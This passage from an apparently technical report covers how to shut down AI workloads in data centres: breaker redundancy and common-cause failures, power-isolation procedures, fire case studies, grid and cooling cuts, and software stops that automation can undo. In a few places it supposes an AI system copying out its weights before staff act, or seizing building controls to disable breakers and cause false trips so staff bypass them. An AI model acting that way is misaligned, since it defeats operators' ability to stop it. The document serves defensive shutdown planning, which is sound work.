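Three devices can do nearly as well if they vote on whether to stop instead of carrying the current themselves. Suppose three monitors watch an AI workload, which stops only when at least two of them vote to stop it. The stop fails if exactly two monitors miss the problem, with probability 3q²(1 − q), or if all three do, with probability q³. The sum is 3q² − 2q³, or about 0.03% when q is 0.01. A false trip also needs at least two mistaken votes, so the same formula with s in place of q gives its probability, about 3 in a million.

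With only two monitors, the planner has to choose which error to tolerate. If either monitor can trigger the stop, the probability of failure on demand is 0.01%, but the probability of a false trip rises to 0.2%. If both must agree, the probability of failure on demand is 1.99% and that of a false trip is 1 in a million. Ye (2020) gives the general rule in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. When a stop needs M votes out of N, it fails if N − M + 1 devices miss the problem, and a false trip happens if M devices act by mistake. Two out of three is the smallest vote in which either error requires two devices to go wrong. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* applies the same mathematics to relay circuits and juries, and identifies conditions under which a vote of this kind is the best design.

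The device that counts the monitors' votes can also fail. Majority voting among unreliable parts comes from lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, points out that the components that take the vote are unreliable too, and calls this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation. If the counting device has a 0.1% probability of failing on demand, the whole arrangement fails about 0.13% of the time, and the counting device causes most of those failures.

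### When one cause defeats every breaker

All these calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. According to *Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018), Moore and Shannon's networks assume that the relays are identical, fail independently and all switch at the same moment. A data centre can easily break the assumption of independence. If a single wire carries the stop signal to all four breakers and has a 1% probability of failing, the probability of a failed cut rises back above 1%, about the same as with one breaker on one path.

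Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a paper on software in digital control systems, defines it as a concurrent failure of two or more components that has a shared cause and a coupling mechanism. The coupling mechanism is whatever exposes all the components to that cause. If four breakers have electronic controllers with the same firmware, a bug is the cause and the shared firmware version is the coupling. Maintenance can have the same effect, for example when a technician disables remote opening on all four breakers before a job and forgets to restore it. Staffing can too, if only one operator has the authority to send the signal and that person cannot be reached.

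*ETMA* (2020), named after a risk-calculation program, analyses a protection circuit in which two breakers depend on shared parts. Both breakers fail in 5.39% of cases. The example's other figures imply a rate of about 1.3% if the breakers were equally reliable and failed independently. Duplicating the current transformer, one of the shared parts, reduces joint failures to 2.26% without changing the breakers.

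Calculations usually account for common causes by splitting each component's failures into those that strike all the components together and those that strike it alone. The common-cause fraction, written β (beta), is the share that strike all the components together. If each component fails with probability q, the probability of a shared failure is βq, and the probability that a given component fails on its own is (1 − β)q.

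The best field measurement of β for stop controls comes from oil and gas. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. It suggests a β of 20% for fire dampers and 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5% for the valves in an earlier industry handbook. The fraction varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment. Like a breaker, a shutdown valve may stay in one position for months and then have to move at once, but it is a different machine in a harsher place, so 12% is a stand-in for a breaker's β. Planners who want figures for breakers could start with the nuclear industry. One of the four volumes of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Event Insights* is about circuit breakers, and Idaho National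 Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* uses 15 years of failure reports.

With β at 12%, the probability that the four breakers fail on demand is about βq + 2[(1 − β)q]². The first term is 0.12% and the second about 0.015%, so the total is roughly 0.14%, nearly seven times the earlier figure. The table applies the same method to the other arrangements. It also uses 12% for false trips, although Ye notes that the two kinds of failure may need different values of β. The last row assumes a perfect counting device.

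| Arrangement | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, β = 12% | Complete false trips per million, independent | Complete false trips per million, β = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path, one breaker | 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two paths, one breaker each | 1.99% | 1.87% | 1 | 121 |
| Two paths, two breakers each | 0.02% | 0.14% | 4 | 123 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 0.03% | 0.14% | 3 | 122 |

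Shared failures improve one figure, the chance that shutdown succeeds. With one breaker on each path, both have to open, and they are more likely to do so together if they also tend to fail together. *Frequently Asked Question*, from the safety-equipment certifier exida, describes the same pattern, in which common causes make one kind of error more likely and the opposite kind less likely, depending on how many devices have to act.

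Adding more breakers cannot bring the probability of failure on demand below βq, which is 0.12% here. A third breaker in series on each path would lower it by only about 0.015 percentage points. Halving β to 6% would lower it to about 0.08%, so money is better spent on making the existing breakers less alike.

This simple model probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* adds a correction that depends on the voting arrangement. Willeke (2016), in *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities*, calls strongly dependent failures "usually fairly rare" and leaves them out. That may be reasonable when estimating the total downtime of a particle accelerator, where thousands of single components can each cause a stoppage, but it does not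 suit a redundant stop control, where independent failures are so unlikely that a rare shared one accounts for most of the risk.

### Where to put the different breakers

Buying breakers from two manufacturers with separate firmware reduces the number of shared causes of failure, but the effect depends on where each make is installed. Suppose the landlord of the example site installs make X throughout path A and make Y throughout path B. If a bug opens every X breaker by mistake, path B keeps the racks running, but if a bug prevents every X breaker from opening, path A stays live and the cut fails.

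The landlord could instead put one X and one Y in series on each path. The Y breakers could then cut both paths even if every X breaker stuck closed, but a bug that opened every X breaker by mistake would turn off the racks. A designer concerned only with uptime would choose the first layout, which fits the usual practice of keeping the A and B sides as separate as possible, while someone who needs a dependable off switch would choose the second. Four different makes would protect against both kinds of bug but would require more spare parts and training.

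Shared causes also make it more likely that a failure affects the whole building. With two breakers on each path for each tenth of the load, the example site has 40 breakers. The probability that some part of the building stays on is about 0.20% if they fail independently and about 0.27% with β at 12%. These totals are similar, but an independent failure would almost always affect only a single tenth of the load, and staff could find and deal with it. With β at 12%, the probability that a shared cause prevents all 40 breakers from opening is 0.12%, or about 1 in 830.

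### Weighing false trips against failed stops

The value of the extra breakers depends partly on how often an emergency cut is needed. Assuming independent failures, the second breaker on each path lowers the probability of a failed cut by 1.97 percentage points and raises the probability of a complete false trip by 3 in a million. If the chance of needing an emergency cut during the period is 1 in 1,000, the extra breakers prevent about 20 failed cuts per million periods and cause about 3 false trips. Leaving aside their purchase price, they are not worth having only if a false trip does more than about six and a half times as much harm as a failed cut. That is conceivable for a bank's payment system but hard to imagine for an AI system that its operator considers dangerous enough to cut off in an emergency.

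False trips can also cause failures on demand. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in the control, leading them to bypass it temporarily or permanently, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. A stop control bypassed for 18 days a year is unavailable about 5% of the time, far more than any two-path figure in the table. Planners who want the control to work therefore have a reason to keep false trips rare, even if uptime doesn't matter to them.

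### What the formulas leave out

The values of 0.01 for q and 0.001 for s are illustrative, not measured from data-centre breakers. The real q also depends on how long ago the breaker was last tested. The comparisons between layouts depend less on these values than the percentages do. For any small q, two paths roughly double the probability of a failed cut, and for any substantial β, shared causes account for most of that probability once each path has a second breaker.

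These formulas also count a cut as a success whether it takes a second or an hour, so they leave out delays such as an operator hesitating or an engineer having to drive in at night. At the example site, the landlord's staff may also need to ask the cloud company which rows to turn off. If a model is sending its weights to an outside server, the copy could be complete before anyone reaches the switch room.

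The formulas are least useful against an intelligent adversary, whether an intruder or an AI system that has gained access to the building's controls, because an adversary, unlike a random fault, can disable the breakers just before staff need them. Anyone who obtains the password for one networked breaker can probably operate all 40, which puts β close to 1 even if the maintenance records give a lower estimate. An adversary could also cause a series of false trips and wait for staff to bypass the control. A breaker that has no network connection and can be opened by hand protects against this threat better than several extra breakers on the same network.

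## Cutting the power

To turn off a rack, staff have to open a breaker between it and every power source that could supply it, including those that start automatically.

### Opening the utility feeds

If an engineer at the example site disconnects only the two utility feeds, the batteries and then the generators keep the racks running. With the usual fuel supply, the AI workload can continue for another 24 to 48 hours, and longer if tankers bring more diesel.

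If the engineer first prevents the generators from starting, the racks will still run until the batteries are drained. Each of the two UPS systems stores 2.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to carry 30 MW for five minutes. The racks would stop after five minutes with only one system in service, but could run for about ten if both were healthy and sharing the load. That delay hardly matters for a training run that has already lasted a month, but it matters a great deal if someone is stealing the model, because a 100-gigabit connection can send a trillion two-byte weights (2 terabytes) in 160 seconds.

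A large storage battery would extend the backup time from minutes to hours. A 150 MWh battery at the example site could carry 30 MW for five hours, sixty times as long as one UPS. An assessor needs to know the battery's power rating as well as its capacity. If its inverters could deliver only 10 MW, it could not support the whole building, but it could run a third of the load for fifteen hours once the rest was disconnected.

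| Action at the example site | What supplies the racks next | How long they keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Open both utility feeds | UPS batteries, then generators | One to two days, or longer with fuel deliveries |
| Disable the generators, then open both feeds | Both UPS systems | About ten minutes |
| The same, with one UPS out of service | The other UPS | Five minutes |
| The same, with a 150 MWh battery added | The storage battery | About five hours |
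| Open the outputs of UPS A only | UPS B | Indefinitely |
| Open the outputs and bypasses of both UPS systems | Nothing | A fraction of a second |

The last row assumes the racks have no batteries of their own. A battery shelf like the one Meta introduced would add a few minutes.

### A procedure for removing the power

The landlord's engineers should work out the first two steps below long before an emergency and keep the result as a marked-up drawing in the switch room.

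1. List every energy source. The example site has two utility feeds, eleven generators and two sets of UPS batteries. The engineers should also look for anything the drawings may omit, such as batteries in the racks, a hired generator or a cable joining the A side to the B side.
2. Find the isolation points nearest the racks. For a single row, these are one breaker on the A side and one on the B side. Once both are open, it no longer matters which sources upstream are live, and the other rows keep running. A crew stopping one row can open these two breakers and go to step 6. If the racks hold batteries, the nearest isolation point is inside the rack, between the batteries and the servers.
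3. Stop the generators from starting. Staff switch the engine controllers from automatic to off before they touch the utility feeds, because the loss of the feeds is what triggers a start. If one master switch disables all eleven engines, someone should have checked that it really does.
4. Open the UPS outputs and bypasses on both paths.
5. Isolate the batteries. Staff open the breaker between each battery bank and its UPS. The batteries stay charged, so their terminals remain dangerous.
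6. Confirm that the load is zero. Someone reads the meters on both sides together, because a zero on the A side may only mean that the B side has taken over. A circuit can also carry no current and still have full voltage, so an electrician tests for voltage at the racks, checking the tester on a known live supply before and after.
7. Lock off. Staff padlock each breaker in the open position, attach a tag with a name and time, and disable any remote control that could close it. The cut then becomes a latched stop.

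For the whole building, step 4 involves the 20 breakers from the earlier calculation, ten on each side. If one electrician needs a minute to reach and open each breaker, the work takes 20 minutes, or half that with two people starting at opposite ends. An electrician working alone who opens the breakers in matching A and B pairs turns off another tenth of the load every two minutes. If the electrician opens all ten A breakers first, the whole load is still running after ten minutes.

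The crew also needs to know which devices can interrupt a live circuit. A breaker can, but a plain isolating switch may be designed to open only after the current has stopped. Opening it under load can create an arc that burns the operator.

Doors, lights, fire detection and monitoring should keep their power throughout. The crew can turn them off by accident in steps 3 to 5, because a designer may well have connected the cameras and door controllers to the servers' UPS to make them reliable. The landlord can instead give them a separate small UPS, fed from upstream of the points that the crew will open. Some electronic locks unlock when they lose power, which lets people escape but also lets anyone reach the halted machines. Others stay locked and may keep the electricians out of the switch room. Liquid-cooled racks also need their pumps for a short time after the chips stop, to remove the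 remaining heat.

### The Strasbourg fire

On 10 March 2021, fire destroyed a building at the Strasbourg data centre of OVH, a French cloud company now called OVHcloud. The *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by France's industrial-accident investigators, BEA-RI, describes a power supply much like the example site's. The Strasbourg site had two 20-kilovolt feeds, diesel generators, and UPS systems with lead batteries. Cutting the power took about an hour and a half, even with OVH's staff helping the fire crews.

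A guard and two technicians were on duty when the alarm sounded. The guard found thick black smoke in a ground-floor power room in the SBG2 building. Video showed that fire had broken out almost simultaneously at a UPS and among its batteries in a separate room. According to TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*, the fire service later described electric arcs more than a metre long around the outer door of the power room. The first crew laid out a hose and waited, because they could not safely use large amounts of water while the equipment was live.

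| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:35 | The fire alarm sounds |
| 00:42 | OVH calls the fire service |
| 00:52 | The fire service alerts the local grid operator |
| 00:58 | Someone gives the order to cut the site's supply; the first crew arrives a minute later |
| 01:13 | OVH cuts backup power to SBG2 |
| 01:27 | The grid operator's team arrives |
| 01:28 | OVH cuts backup power to the three other working buildings |
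| 01:50 | The grid operator disconnects the site remotely, at a substation upstream |
| 02:14 | Current is still present in SBG2, which is now fully ablaze |
| About 02:30 | The site is electrically safe, by the investigators' estimate |
| 03:28 | No current remains on the site |
| 10:02 | The fire is out |

BEA-RI gives several reasons for the delay. The site had no easily accessible switch that disconnected everything. Its own substations were close to the fire, and the grid operator had already ruled out working on the one that fed SBG2, because it belonged to OVH. The power therefore had to be cut at the substation upstream, which took longer to arrange. The generators would start automatically whenever the supply failed, so OVH's staff had to disable them first. Nobody knew precisely how long the charged batteries would last. The investigators estimated about 20 minutes, which roughly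 fits the current that firefighters noted in SBG2 24 minutes after the grid disconnection.

The fire service's own report appears to differ. According to a summary posted to the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, the site had no general cut-off and its supply was effectively disconnected only at 03:28, when current was still present in the UPS units. Most of the difference arises because the times refer to different events. OVH cut the backup sources at 01:13 and 01:28, while the grid was still supplying the site. The grid supply ended at 01:50, and the batteries kept parts of the site live after that.

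The two reports still conflict over 03:28, because according to the investigators there was no current anywhere on the site from that moment. The firefighters may have meant that the UPS units still held a charge, as a battery can long after it is disconnected, but neither account settles this. A crew at another site should assume that a UPS is dangerous until someone has tested it, regardless of how long ago the power was cut or what the grid operator says.

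The fire also damaged a neighbouring building, and at the worst point about 3.6 million websites were unavailable. ITPro's *Investigation underway into cause of OVH data centre fire* reported that OVH had to switch off every server on the site, including those in two unaffected buildings. BEA-RI concluded that redundant supplies and generators can hinder the emergency services if a site has no procedure and no simple means of switching them off. It recommended that operators be able to isolate a site without waiting for an outside company, and that OVH rehearse doing so.

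In its reply, OVH (2022) said it had rewritten its electrical drawings and cut-off instructions so that fire crews could follow them. It was also working on remote switches for individual zones, so that a cut in one area would not disconnect customers in another. The same switches would suit an AI developer who needs to shut off one hall while the rest of the building keeps running.

Strasbourg hosted websites, but most AI sites with generators and a UPS have the same obstacles in their power supply. However, the 92 minutes between the order and the estimated time of safety is a poor forecast of how long a shutdown would take without a fire. Smoke and flames kept electricians away from the nearest substations. On an ordinary night at the example site, they could walk straight to the switchgear. But an electrician who gets a phone call about a misbehaving model may want to check with a manager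 first, since the reason for cutting the power would be less obvious than it was at Strasbourg.

### Isolating batteries

On 26 September 2025, a fire stopped all 709 government systems in the National Information Resources Service's data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. Contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries from the computer rooms to the basement for safety when one sparked, according to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a policy paper from the country's national AI strategy committee. The fire burned out a fifth-floor computer room, and full recovery took 95 days.

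Officials first said the crew had cut the power beforehand. The Korea Times (2025) quoted one as saying that workers had shut off the supply to disconnect cables but sparks had appeared anyway. Workers and officials also said the sparks came about 40 minutes after the cut, a claim that police wanted to verify, according to Batteries News.

The state auditors reached a different conclusion a year later. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), they found that workers had dismantled the battery racks without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable terminals. The auditors presume that sparks between two of the racks started the fire. The main contractor had subcontracted the work to firms that were not registered for electrical construction and which worked without the battery manufacturer's help.

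The early statements and the audit may be partly compatible. Someone could have switched off the supply to the UPS and left the batteries connected to one another, still charged. No published account identifies exactly which breakers were open, but the word "fully" in the audit suggests that some isolation had taken place. The audit deserves more weight than the early statements, which came from people with an interest in showing they had followed the rules.

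In *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder*, written for the Uptime Institute, Talib (2025) places the burning battery in the basement. This contradicts the official Korean account, but Talib's technical points hold in either location. Some of the cells were 11 years old, and a surge of current during disconnection or reconnection can trigger a failure that ends in thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster than it can lose heat. In step 5 of the procedure, the crew should therefore open the battery breaker and leave the cables connected. An emergency stop does not require unplugging the batteries, which is a separate job for specialists.

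The auditors also criticised the response to the fire. Staff did not cut power to the computer room before firefighters arrived, although their own manual told them to, and they asked the crews not to use water. Five months before the fire, an official had turned away a fire-safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone (The Korea Times, *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire*, 2026). The acting head of the fire agency told parliament that firefighters had trouble getting the building's drawings during the fire (The Asia Business Daily, *Acting Fire Agency Chief*, 2025). An AI developer that guards its model weights has the same reason to keep outsiders away from its halls and drawings. It can avoid this problem by giving the local fire service a drawing of the power isolation points, which need not reveal anything about the computers.

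The government had ordered the move to the basement because of an earlier fire. In October 2022, batteries burned in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo that housed Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and the fire service cut power to the whole building. EPRI's *Failure Event*, an entry in an electricity research institute's database of battery accidents, records Kakao's statement that the unexpected cut prevented it from recovering its data. The cut did what the firefighters needed, but nobody had prepared the computers for it. A training run with a recent checkpoint in another building would lose less, but logs held only in the servers' memory would be gone.

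On 3 December 2026 a South Korean government committee approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and moving major data-centre equipment, as Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire* reports.

### Emergency power off

An EPO button would have given the Strasbourg crews the single switch they lacked, provided it was connected to every power source. The button sends a signal to breakers elsewhere, usually in one of two ways. With a shunt trip, the signal energises a coil that opens the breaker, so the button does nothing if a wire is broken or the control supply is dead. With an undervoltage release, a coil holds the breaker closed until the button cuts the coil's power, so a broken wire also turns the racks off. A shunt trip is therefore more likely to fail when needed but less likely to cut the power by accident. An assessor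 can usually tell from the breaker schedule which one a site uses.

NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies, includes a control called PE-10, "Emergency Shutoff", for systems whose failure would do moderate or severe harm. An organisation must be able to shut off power to the systems or components it selects. It must put the switches in locations it chooses, where authorised staff can reach them, and protect them from unauthorised use. A site could meet PE-10 with a switch that covers one room, and the control does not specify what should happen to the generators or how to prove that the power is off. PE-10 applies to a private AI site only if a contract or a federal customer requires it.

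The other main American rule is Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which covers rooms for information technology equipment. Article 645 is optional, but a designer who follows it gets more freedom in wiring the room and in return must provide a means of disconnecting the electronic equipment and the room's dedicated cooling. For most UPS systems in the room, this must also disconnect the battery from its load. A designer can instead wire the room under the code's general rules and install no EPO button.

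The exception that EC&M describes offers a third option, which is to replace the buttons with an approved disconnection plan and qualified staff. For an AI stop, this could work better than a button, because the person on shift can turn off one hall and leave the cameras running. If the night shift has never read the plan, however, the site has no button and nobody on duty at night who knows the procedure.

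Owners dislike emergency power-off (EPO) buttons because people press them by mistake. In January 2005 the blogging service LiveJournal went offline after another customer pressed the EPO button in the Seattle data centre they shared. A cover prevents accidental bumps, but it does little to stop someone with a grievance from pressing the button. In April 2007 a contractor at California's grid operator broke the glass over a button in its Folsom data centre and deliberately pressed it.

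Sites therefore add lifting covers, alarms that sound when someone raises the cover, key switches, or a second button that must be pressed at the same time. A cover adds a second or two in an emergency. A key switch can cause a much longer delay if the only person with the key is at home. Two buttons far apart require two people, which protects against a lone saboteur but also prevents a guard working alone at night from cutting the power. For the example site, a covered button in a staffed control room, with a camera on it, would be a reasonable compromise. It should open the UPS outputs and bypasses on both paths, disable the generators and isolate the batteries, without affecting the doors, lights or monitoring.

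An emergency power off (EPO) button is a crude way to stop an AI workload. It wipes the servers' working memory and cuts power to every customer in the area it covers. The power normally stays off until someone resets the button, but a person who does not know why the power went off may do so within minutes, so the crew should also lock the breakers open.

### Cutting the supply from outside

A utility can disconnect a data centre without entering it. At Strasbourg, the grid operator did this remotely 58 minutes after the first call. If the site has backup power, though, people outside may see its load disappear from the grid while the computers keep running.

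This happened by accident, and on a large scale, in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. A piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and automatic attempts to restore the line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load, equal to fifty of the example site, left the grid almost at once, according to a January 2025 incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. The data centres' own protection systems, not the utility, had moved the load to backup power. Some of these systems count voltage dips, switch to backup after three within a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand.

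From the grid side, the event would have looked like a mass shutdown. An official who orders a disconnection therefore cannot use the utility's meter to confirm that an AI workload has stopped, and needs a reading from between the UPS and the racks. Losing that much demand at once also raises voltage and frequency on the grid, and operators have to bring them back down. A planned disconnection of several large campuses should therefore take place in stages, with the grid operator's agreement.

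Texas Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, requires utilities to arrange in advance for equipment that can remotely disconnect most sites of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025. The equipment is for emergencies in which the grid runs short and utilities have to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. Some press reports called this a "kill switch" for data centres, but it cuts only the grid connection. The legislators wanted the demand off the grid and were content for the computers to run on diesel. The rule on disclosing backup generators that Willkie describes comes from the same law.

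The equipment could still be useful for stopping AI workloads. A lean training hall whose chips have no generators or large batteries would go off when the utility cut the power. At a site like the example building, someone inside would first have to disable the generators, and the batteries would still run the computers for ten minutes after the cut. Someone outside could also stop the fuel deliveries, but the tanks would last a day or two. At a self-powered campus, someone outside could close the valve on the gas pipeline, but any batteries and diesel generators would keep working. These controls are most useful for keeping a site off after a crew inside has stopped it, because restarting 30 MW of computers without the grid requires fuel, working generators and people willing to run them.

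### Turning off the cooling

Someone who can reach the building's cooling controls but not its breakers could shut computers down by letting the chips overheat, because computers turn themselves off when they get too hot. The time this takes is hard to predict because it depends on how much cold air or water is left in the system. CENELEC estimates a minute or more for ordinary computers. If dense AI hardware warmed by 1°C a second and had 40°C to spare, it would reach its limit in 40 seconds.

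Stored cooling can extend this considerably, and a Tier IV site must have uninterrupted cooling. A 200-cubic-metre tank of chilled water absorbs about 8.4 gigajoules as it warms by 10°C. If 24 MW of the example site's 30 MW load reaches the computers and becomes heat, such a tank could absorb that heat for nearly six minutes. Someone who turned off the chillers but left the pumps running would see no effect on the chips until the tank had warmed.

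The workload would not stop cleanly after that either. Chips slow down as they approach their temperature limit, which reduces their heat and delays the shutdown. A training run that needs thousands of chips working in step would probably stall when the first few shut down. Inference could continue on the cooler racks, and with less equipment heating the hall, the temperature might settle at a level where part of the service keeps running for hours. The control plane and storage, which produce much less heat, could keep running after the chips shut down and restart jobs when cooling returned.

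Heat can also ruin disks that hold the logs and checkpoints, shorten the life of the chips and stress lithium batteries in or near the racks. It makes the room dangerous for the electricians who could open the breakers. Removing the cooling does not keep the workload off either, since anyone who restarts the chillers can bring the surviving machines back. It makes sense only as a last resort, when nobody can reach the power controls and the harm from letting the workload continue clearly exceeds the value of the hardware and the evidence on it.

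## Stopping work through software and networks

Opening every breaker at the example site takes two electricians about ten minutes and turns off everything those breakers feed. A software command can end one job in seconds without affecting the neighbouring jobs, the logs or the cooling. But the command relies on more equipment than a breaker does, and operators have set up much of that equipment to restart work that stops.

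### Six steps and what they depend on

The table lists the steps roughly from mildest to most drastic. The speeds are rough estimates for systems that are working properly, not measurements.

| Step | What must still work | Speed | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new jobs and requests | The gateways that accept requests and the scheduler that accepts jobs | Seconds to minutes | Training runs and requests already in progress |
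| Revoke credentials | The login system and every service that checks with it | Seconds to hours | Jobs already started, and often sessions already open |
| Save a checkpoint | The training program, the internal network and the storage | Minutes | The whole job, until someone ends it |
| End the job | The control plane and a program on each server that obeys it | Seconds to a minute | The servers, and any software that could restart the job |
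| Isolate the cluster's network | The switches and a way to configure them, or someone who can unplug cables | Seconds to minutes | Any computation that needs nothing from outside |
| Switch the servers off | The out-of-band network, the management controllers and their passwords | Minutes for a whole building | Storage and network equipment, unless staff include them |

Staff can change the order of the steps. If a model is sending its weights out, they would isolate the network first, but they need to keep a management connection open so that the server can still receive the command to end the job.

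A single routing rule can block most of a service. On 24 June 2025, a faulty rule at OpenAI sent requests for its chat models to the wrong servers, and most of them failed for 13 minutes until engineers removed the rule, according to OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API*. A deliberate block could take effect as quickly, but anyone with access to the routing settings could lift it just as quickly. The block would also have to cover every way of reaching the service. When a networking supplier's mistake blocked many visitors to OpenAI's websites for about three hours on 18 November 2025, OpenAI reported that its phone apps kept working, as did its API, through which other companies' programs send requests.

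A block takes longer if engineers have to prepare it during the emergency. In a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, had a "red-button" to disable the faulty part ready after about 25, and finished installing it everywhere within 40, according to the company's incident report, quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

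Revoking credentials prevents people and programs from starting anything new. But logging in usually gives a user a token, a digital pass that works until it expires. On 21 July 2026, database restarts prevented some people from signing in to ChatGPT for about 22 minutes and later for another 10. OpenAI reports that users who had already signed in could carry on, and that the failure did not directly affect the models. To remove users who are already signed in, staff would have to cancel their tokens, and every service that accepts tokens would have to check for cancellations. Staff also need an emergency account that the revocation does not affect, or they may lock themselves out before they can end the job.

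A job keeps running while it saves a checkpoint. In a common training setup, the file takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. Writing it at 100 gigabytes a second would take 140 seconds, almost as long as the 160 seconds in which a thief could send out the weights. The training program usually writes the file itself, so staff who distrust the program may prefer to end the job at once without saving a checkpoint. Someone could still resume the run from an earlier checkpoint.

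To end a job, the control plane instructs a small program on each server to close the job's processes. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source control plane, gives them 30 seconds to exit by default and then kills them. An overloaded control plane may not complete these steps. For nearly nine hours in May 2025, a configuration error left some of Google's Spot VMs, cheap virtual machines that Google can reclaim at short notice, stuck partway through termination. The backlog slowed commands to create, change or delete machines in two American regions, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). At the peak, a typical command took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Machines that were already running continued normally, so a customer trying to stop one could have had to wait. Google did not charge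 for the stuck machines, so the end of billing is poor evidence that a machine has stopped.

Isolating the network leaves the chips powered. A training run spread across many servers stalls once they can no longer exchange results, but a job that fits on one server can continue. On the night of 9 June 2025, a routine update accidentally isolated many of OpenAI's GPU servers by deleting their network routes. OpenAI could not reconnect them quickly because it had no "break-glass" tool for bypassing the normal access route in an emergency. Its engineers began reinstalling the servers' software at 2:00 am, nearly two and a half hours after the trouble began, and finished restoring service 13 hours later. An operator who isolates a cluster on purpose could also lose the ability to send it commands while jobs are still running.

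Out-of-band management is the usual way around this. If the example site has eight chips per server, its 20,000 chips fill 2,500 servers. A tool that switches off 100 servers every five seconds would finish in about two minutes. If 1% of the management controllers do not respond, 25 servers with a total of 200 chips stay on, enough to run copies of a large model. Staff should also check whether servers are set to start automatically when power returns.

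Management controllers work beneath the operating system and its defences, which makes them useful in a stop and also attractive to attackers. Operators therefore keep them on a restricted network with separate passwords. The people who would carry out a stop need access to that network at night and when the main network is down.

### How reliability software undoes a stop

Most control planes work from a desired state, a stored description of what should be running, such as "twenty copies of this model". A program called a controller repeatedly compares this description with what is actually running and corrects any difference. If a server fails and three copies stop, the controller starts three more elsewhere. It also replaces copies that an engineer stops on purpose, because the description still specifies twenty.

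Schedulers for training jobs have a similar effect. Slurm, a common one, can put a job back in the queue when one of its servers fails, and the job then resumes from its last checkpoint. Ending a job also frees its chips for other work. In a London trial described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), the scheduler launched new jobs whenever chips became available. If someone had ended a job there without also closing the queue, another would soon have replaced it.

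Work can also move between cities. In another test, Williams and colleagues ran the same model on 80 Nvidia H100 chips in Ashburn, Virginia, and 80 in Chicago, and limited each Ashburn chip to 375 watts for three hours. A load balancer, which shares requests between servers, detected that Ashburn had less capacity and sent more requests to Chicago. An autoscaler, which adds copies of a model as demand rises, then brought more Chicago chips into use. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kilowatts, and the average wait for the start of an answer from Ashburn grew by only about 30 milliseconds. Williams and colleagues call this "live inference traffic" in their introduction, but the requests came from a testing tool. The rerouting was real, however, and needed no human decision. An official reading only the Ashburn meter would have recorded a successful reduction and missed the work that had moved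 to Chicago.

Programs also tend to retry requests that get no answer. On 20 April 2026, after a brief fault in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests, retries and automatic rerouting worsened the overload and hindered recovery, according to OpenAI. If one site were deliberately stopped, the retries would go to whichever sites were still running. Automation can also act without any user involved. An automated restart caused the second of the July 2026 login failures, and OpenAI had to work with its supplier to disable it.

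### Changing the desired state first

The remedy is to change the desired state everywhere before stopping any machines, and then to latch the result.

1. Freeze the automation. Staff suspend autoscaling, failover between sites, automatic job restarts and any deployment tool that reapplies saved settings.
2. Set the desired number of copies to zero in every control plane that could run the workload, and remove its training jobs from the queues.
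3. Check that each control plane has stored the change.
4. End the jobs, and switch off any server that does not comply.
5. Latch the stop with a rule that rejects any attempt to start the workload. The rule has to survive a restart of the control plane and the restoration of an old backup.

Finding every control plane takes care. In July 2025 a faulty code change reached an OpenAI cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* explains that the cluster also managed some models that customers were using. An operator who relied on the cluster's label would have looked for those models in the wrong place.

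Suppose the AI developer runs a service at the example site and at two others, East and West. Each site runs 20 copies of the model. Users send 3,600 requests a second, split evenly, so each copy handles 60. A copy can handle at most 100, and the autoscaler adds copies when the average per copy rises above 60.

Staff at the example site kill their 20 copies, and the local controller replaces them within minutes. Staff then switch off the servers. The load balancer sends the site's 1,200 requests a second to East and West, which now receive 1,800 each, or 90 per copy. No user gets an error. The autoscaler adds ten copies at each site to bring the average back to 60 requests a second per copy, and the service again has 60 copies in total. If staff switch off East next, West receives all 3,600 requests a second, but its 30 copies can handle only 3,000. Users see errors for the first time, and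 the autoscaler starts another 30 copies if West has enough chips.

In the correct order, staff freeze the autoscaler and failover, set the desired number of copies to zero at all three sites, and only then end the 60 copies. No controller replaces them, and the load balancer has nowhere to send requests.

If West fails to confirm the change, staff should not leave the other sites running while they find out why. They can block users' requests to West, stop the other two sites, and turn off West's servers through out-of-band management or at the breakers. West's control plane still holds the old instruction to run 20 copies, so its servers have to stay off until someone corrects that instruction. As with power paths, each additional site is another place where the stop can fail.

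### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

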